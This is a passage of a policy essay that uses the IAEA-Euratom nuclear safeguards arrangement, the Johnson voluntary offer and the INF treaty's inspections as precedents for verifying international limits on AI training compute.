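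The details took several more years. The agreement was an essential precondition for West German ratification of the treaty, according to Tsuzaki (2014) in *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions to Bring forward the Conclusion of the IAEA-EURATOM Agreement*. The two agencies and seven countries signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973, and it took effect in 1977. David Fischer of the IAEA pointed out at the time that it covered more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons (in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*).

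The protocol in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany …* (1973) sets out the division of work:

1. Operators send their reports to Euratom, which checks them and keeps central accounts.

2. Euratom passes on the changes in each inventory to the IAEA every month.

3. The two agencies examine the design of each plant together and agree in advance how many days each of them will spend on inspections there.

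4. IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections. Where watching is enough for their purposes, they only watch, but they can make their own checks in urgent and unforeseen cases.

5. For most measurements, the IAEA takes its samples from the same randomly chosen batches as Euratom.

The IAEA must also make independent measurements rather than simply accept Euratom's figures. Fischer described the IAEA's samples as a "thin" layer on top of Euratom's "fatter" one.

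How much the thin layer can detect depends on who is cheating. Suppose that one record in a hundred at a plant is false, and that Euratom checks 300 records and the IAEA rechecks 60 of those. If Euratom is honest, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 95 per cent. If Euratom is covering up for the operator, only the IAEA's 60 checks count, and the chance falls to 45 per cent. If Euratom's fraud were widespread, with a tenth of its results false, those 60 checks would have a 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one false result. A few carefully chosen false entries would be much harder to catch.

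Critics called the arrangement self-inspection. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, had from the start fought Euratom's right to run its own safeguards. He argued that it undermined the agency's main task and that other regions would demand the same right, perhaps through a "Latinatom".

The main answer is that Euratom was independent of the companies it inspected and belonged to no single government. Fischer explained that the IAEA's rules required it to take an inspectorate's independence from operators into account, and allowed it to do less checking of its own where the inspectorate was independent. Euratom could also punish violations. A West German company that wanted to divert plutonium would have had to deceive or corrupt officials from several countries. This did not fully answer the Soviet worry that the members might all cover for one another, so the IAEA's own measurements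 mattered.

The two inspectorates found it hard to work together. The European Commission (1979) described "lengthy and difficult discussions" with the IAEA about how to carry out the agreement. These discussions led to compromises such as joint inspection teams.

### National AI regulators as bookkeepers

National AI regulators could keep the compute accounts for their own countries. States outside Euratom already keep their own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them. American companies would probably rather show their logs to an American regulator than to a foreign inspector, and a regulator with permanent staff at a large data centre could notice problems sooner.

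But a national regulator, even one independent of developers, lacks the independence from national governments that made Euratom more credible. If its own government orders a forbidden training run, the regulator is unlikely to report it. The European Union could offer something closer to Euratom for data centres in its member states, but this would not help with those in the United States and China.

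A national regulator could still help show who was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government with good oversight should normally discover a company's violation before an international body does. If the government reports the violation promptly, the company probably acted alone, but if the government doesn't report it, the other parties have reason to suspect that the government was involved.

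*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses another possible model, the Financial Action Task Force, whose member states adopt common rules against money laundering and review how well each member applies them. This model needs no formal treaty, so it could start relatively soon. The reviews can show whether a country has a working regulator, but without independent measurements they would probably miss a single hidden run.

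*Who Watches?*, another Uppsala analysis of arms control inspections, recommends that governments focus first on overseeing domestic developers, while preparing for a later international inspectorate. Domestic oversight would produce the records that an outside body needs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put more emphasis on the inspectorate. They want a new organisation modelled partly on the one that verifies the ban on chemical weapons, which has experience of working with industry.

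### Equal burdens

Other European Community members and Japan shared West Germany's complaint about unequal inspections. They feared that inspections would expose trade secrets and disrupt their factories.

According to the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, President Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA safeguard all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The two offers helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

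The United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the states without nuclear weapons put together, so the IAEA would have had to double its safeguards budget to accept their offers in full. Australia proposed that inspectors concentrate on plants that had advanced designs or were important to international competition. West Germany, Italy and Japan agreed.

The American agreement took effect in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's offer. The United States listed more than 200 plants, and the IAEA initially chose two power reactors and one fuel factory for full inspection. It replaced them with others about every two years.

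Despite these numbers, the offer was more than a token gesture toward fairness. By the end of 1984 the IAEA had selected every American factory that made fuel for commercial power reactors, either for inspection or for a lighter system of records and reports. These were the plants that competed with West German ones. For two years inspectors also had limited unannounced access to the most sensitive part of a new enrichment plant.

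The offer was almost worthless as a check on the United States, because Washington decided which plants were eligible and could remove any that became relevant to national security. It could also withdraw nuclear material for any purpose, including weapons. This was consistent with the treaty. France, the Soviet Union and China later made voluntary offers of their own.

### When the great powers are the ones to inspect

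Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two strongest states agreed on rules that mainly restricted others. An AI agreement would be worth little unless it restricted the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. Bonn's complaint would then be easier to settle, since the two main parties would inspect each other under the same rules.

A 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles is a good precedent for this. Under the treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both countries accepted the same intrusion, and each checked what left the other's factory at an agreed exit, much as the Karlsruhe engineers had proposed.

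Equal rules could still burden countries unequally. The country with more data centres would have to open more of them to inspection, and the one with better methods would lose more from a leak.

National security exclusions would be a much larger problem than they were for the voluntary offers. Military sites with 1 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would hold 202,000 of them. If those chips performed like H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. An exclusion like the one in Johnson's offer would therefore defeat the agreement.

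Harack and colleagues suggest a way to include military chips without revealing where they are. Inspectors would examine a small data centre inside a shipping container and seal it. The armed forces could then move the container anywhere, as long as its instruments kept sending evidence that nobody had opened it or broken the rules. If the signal stopped for too long, they would have to bring the container back for inspection. A rival could try to locate the container by causing a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse and noting when its sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors might help, but the idea is still speculative.

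The Euratom arrangement would also save much less effort between the United States and China. The IAEA could check only a small sample because it had some reason to trust Euratom. In the earlier example, an American inspectorate that assumed Chinese regulators might falsify their results would want to check all 300 records itself, and the Chinese would want to do the same in the United States. National regulators could still prepare the accounts, but this would not reduce outside checks by much.

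Other countries would eventually have to be included, because a company could otherwise move its training to a data centre outside the United States and China. The Soviet Union was willing to open its allies to IAEA inspection if West Germany was inspected too, according to an account published by the IAEA. The United States and China might make similar bargains about their partners. If they asked other countries to accept inspections while exempting some of their own sites, those countries could make the same objection that West Germany and Japan made in 1967.
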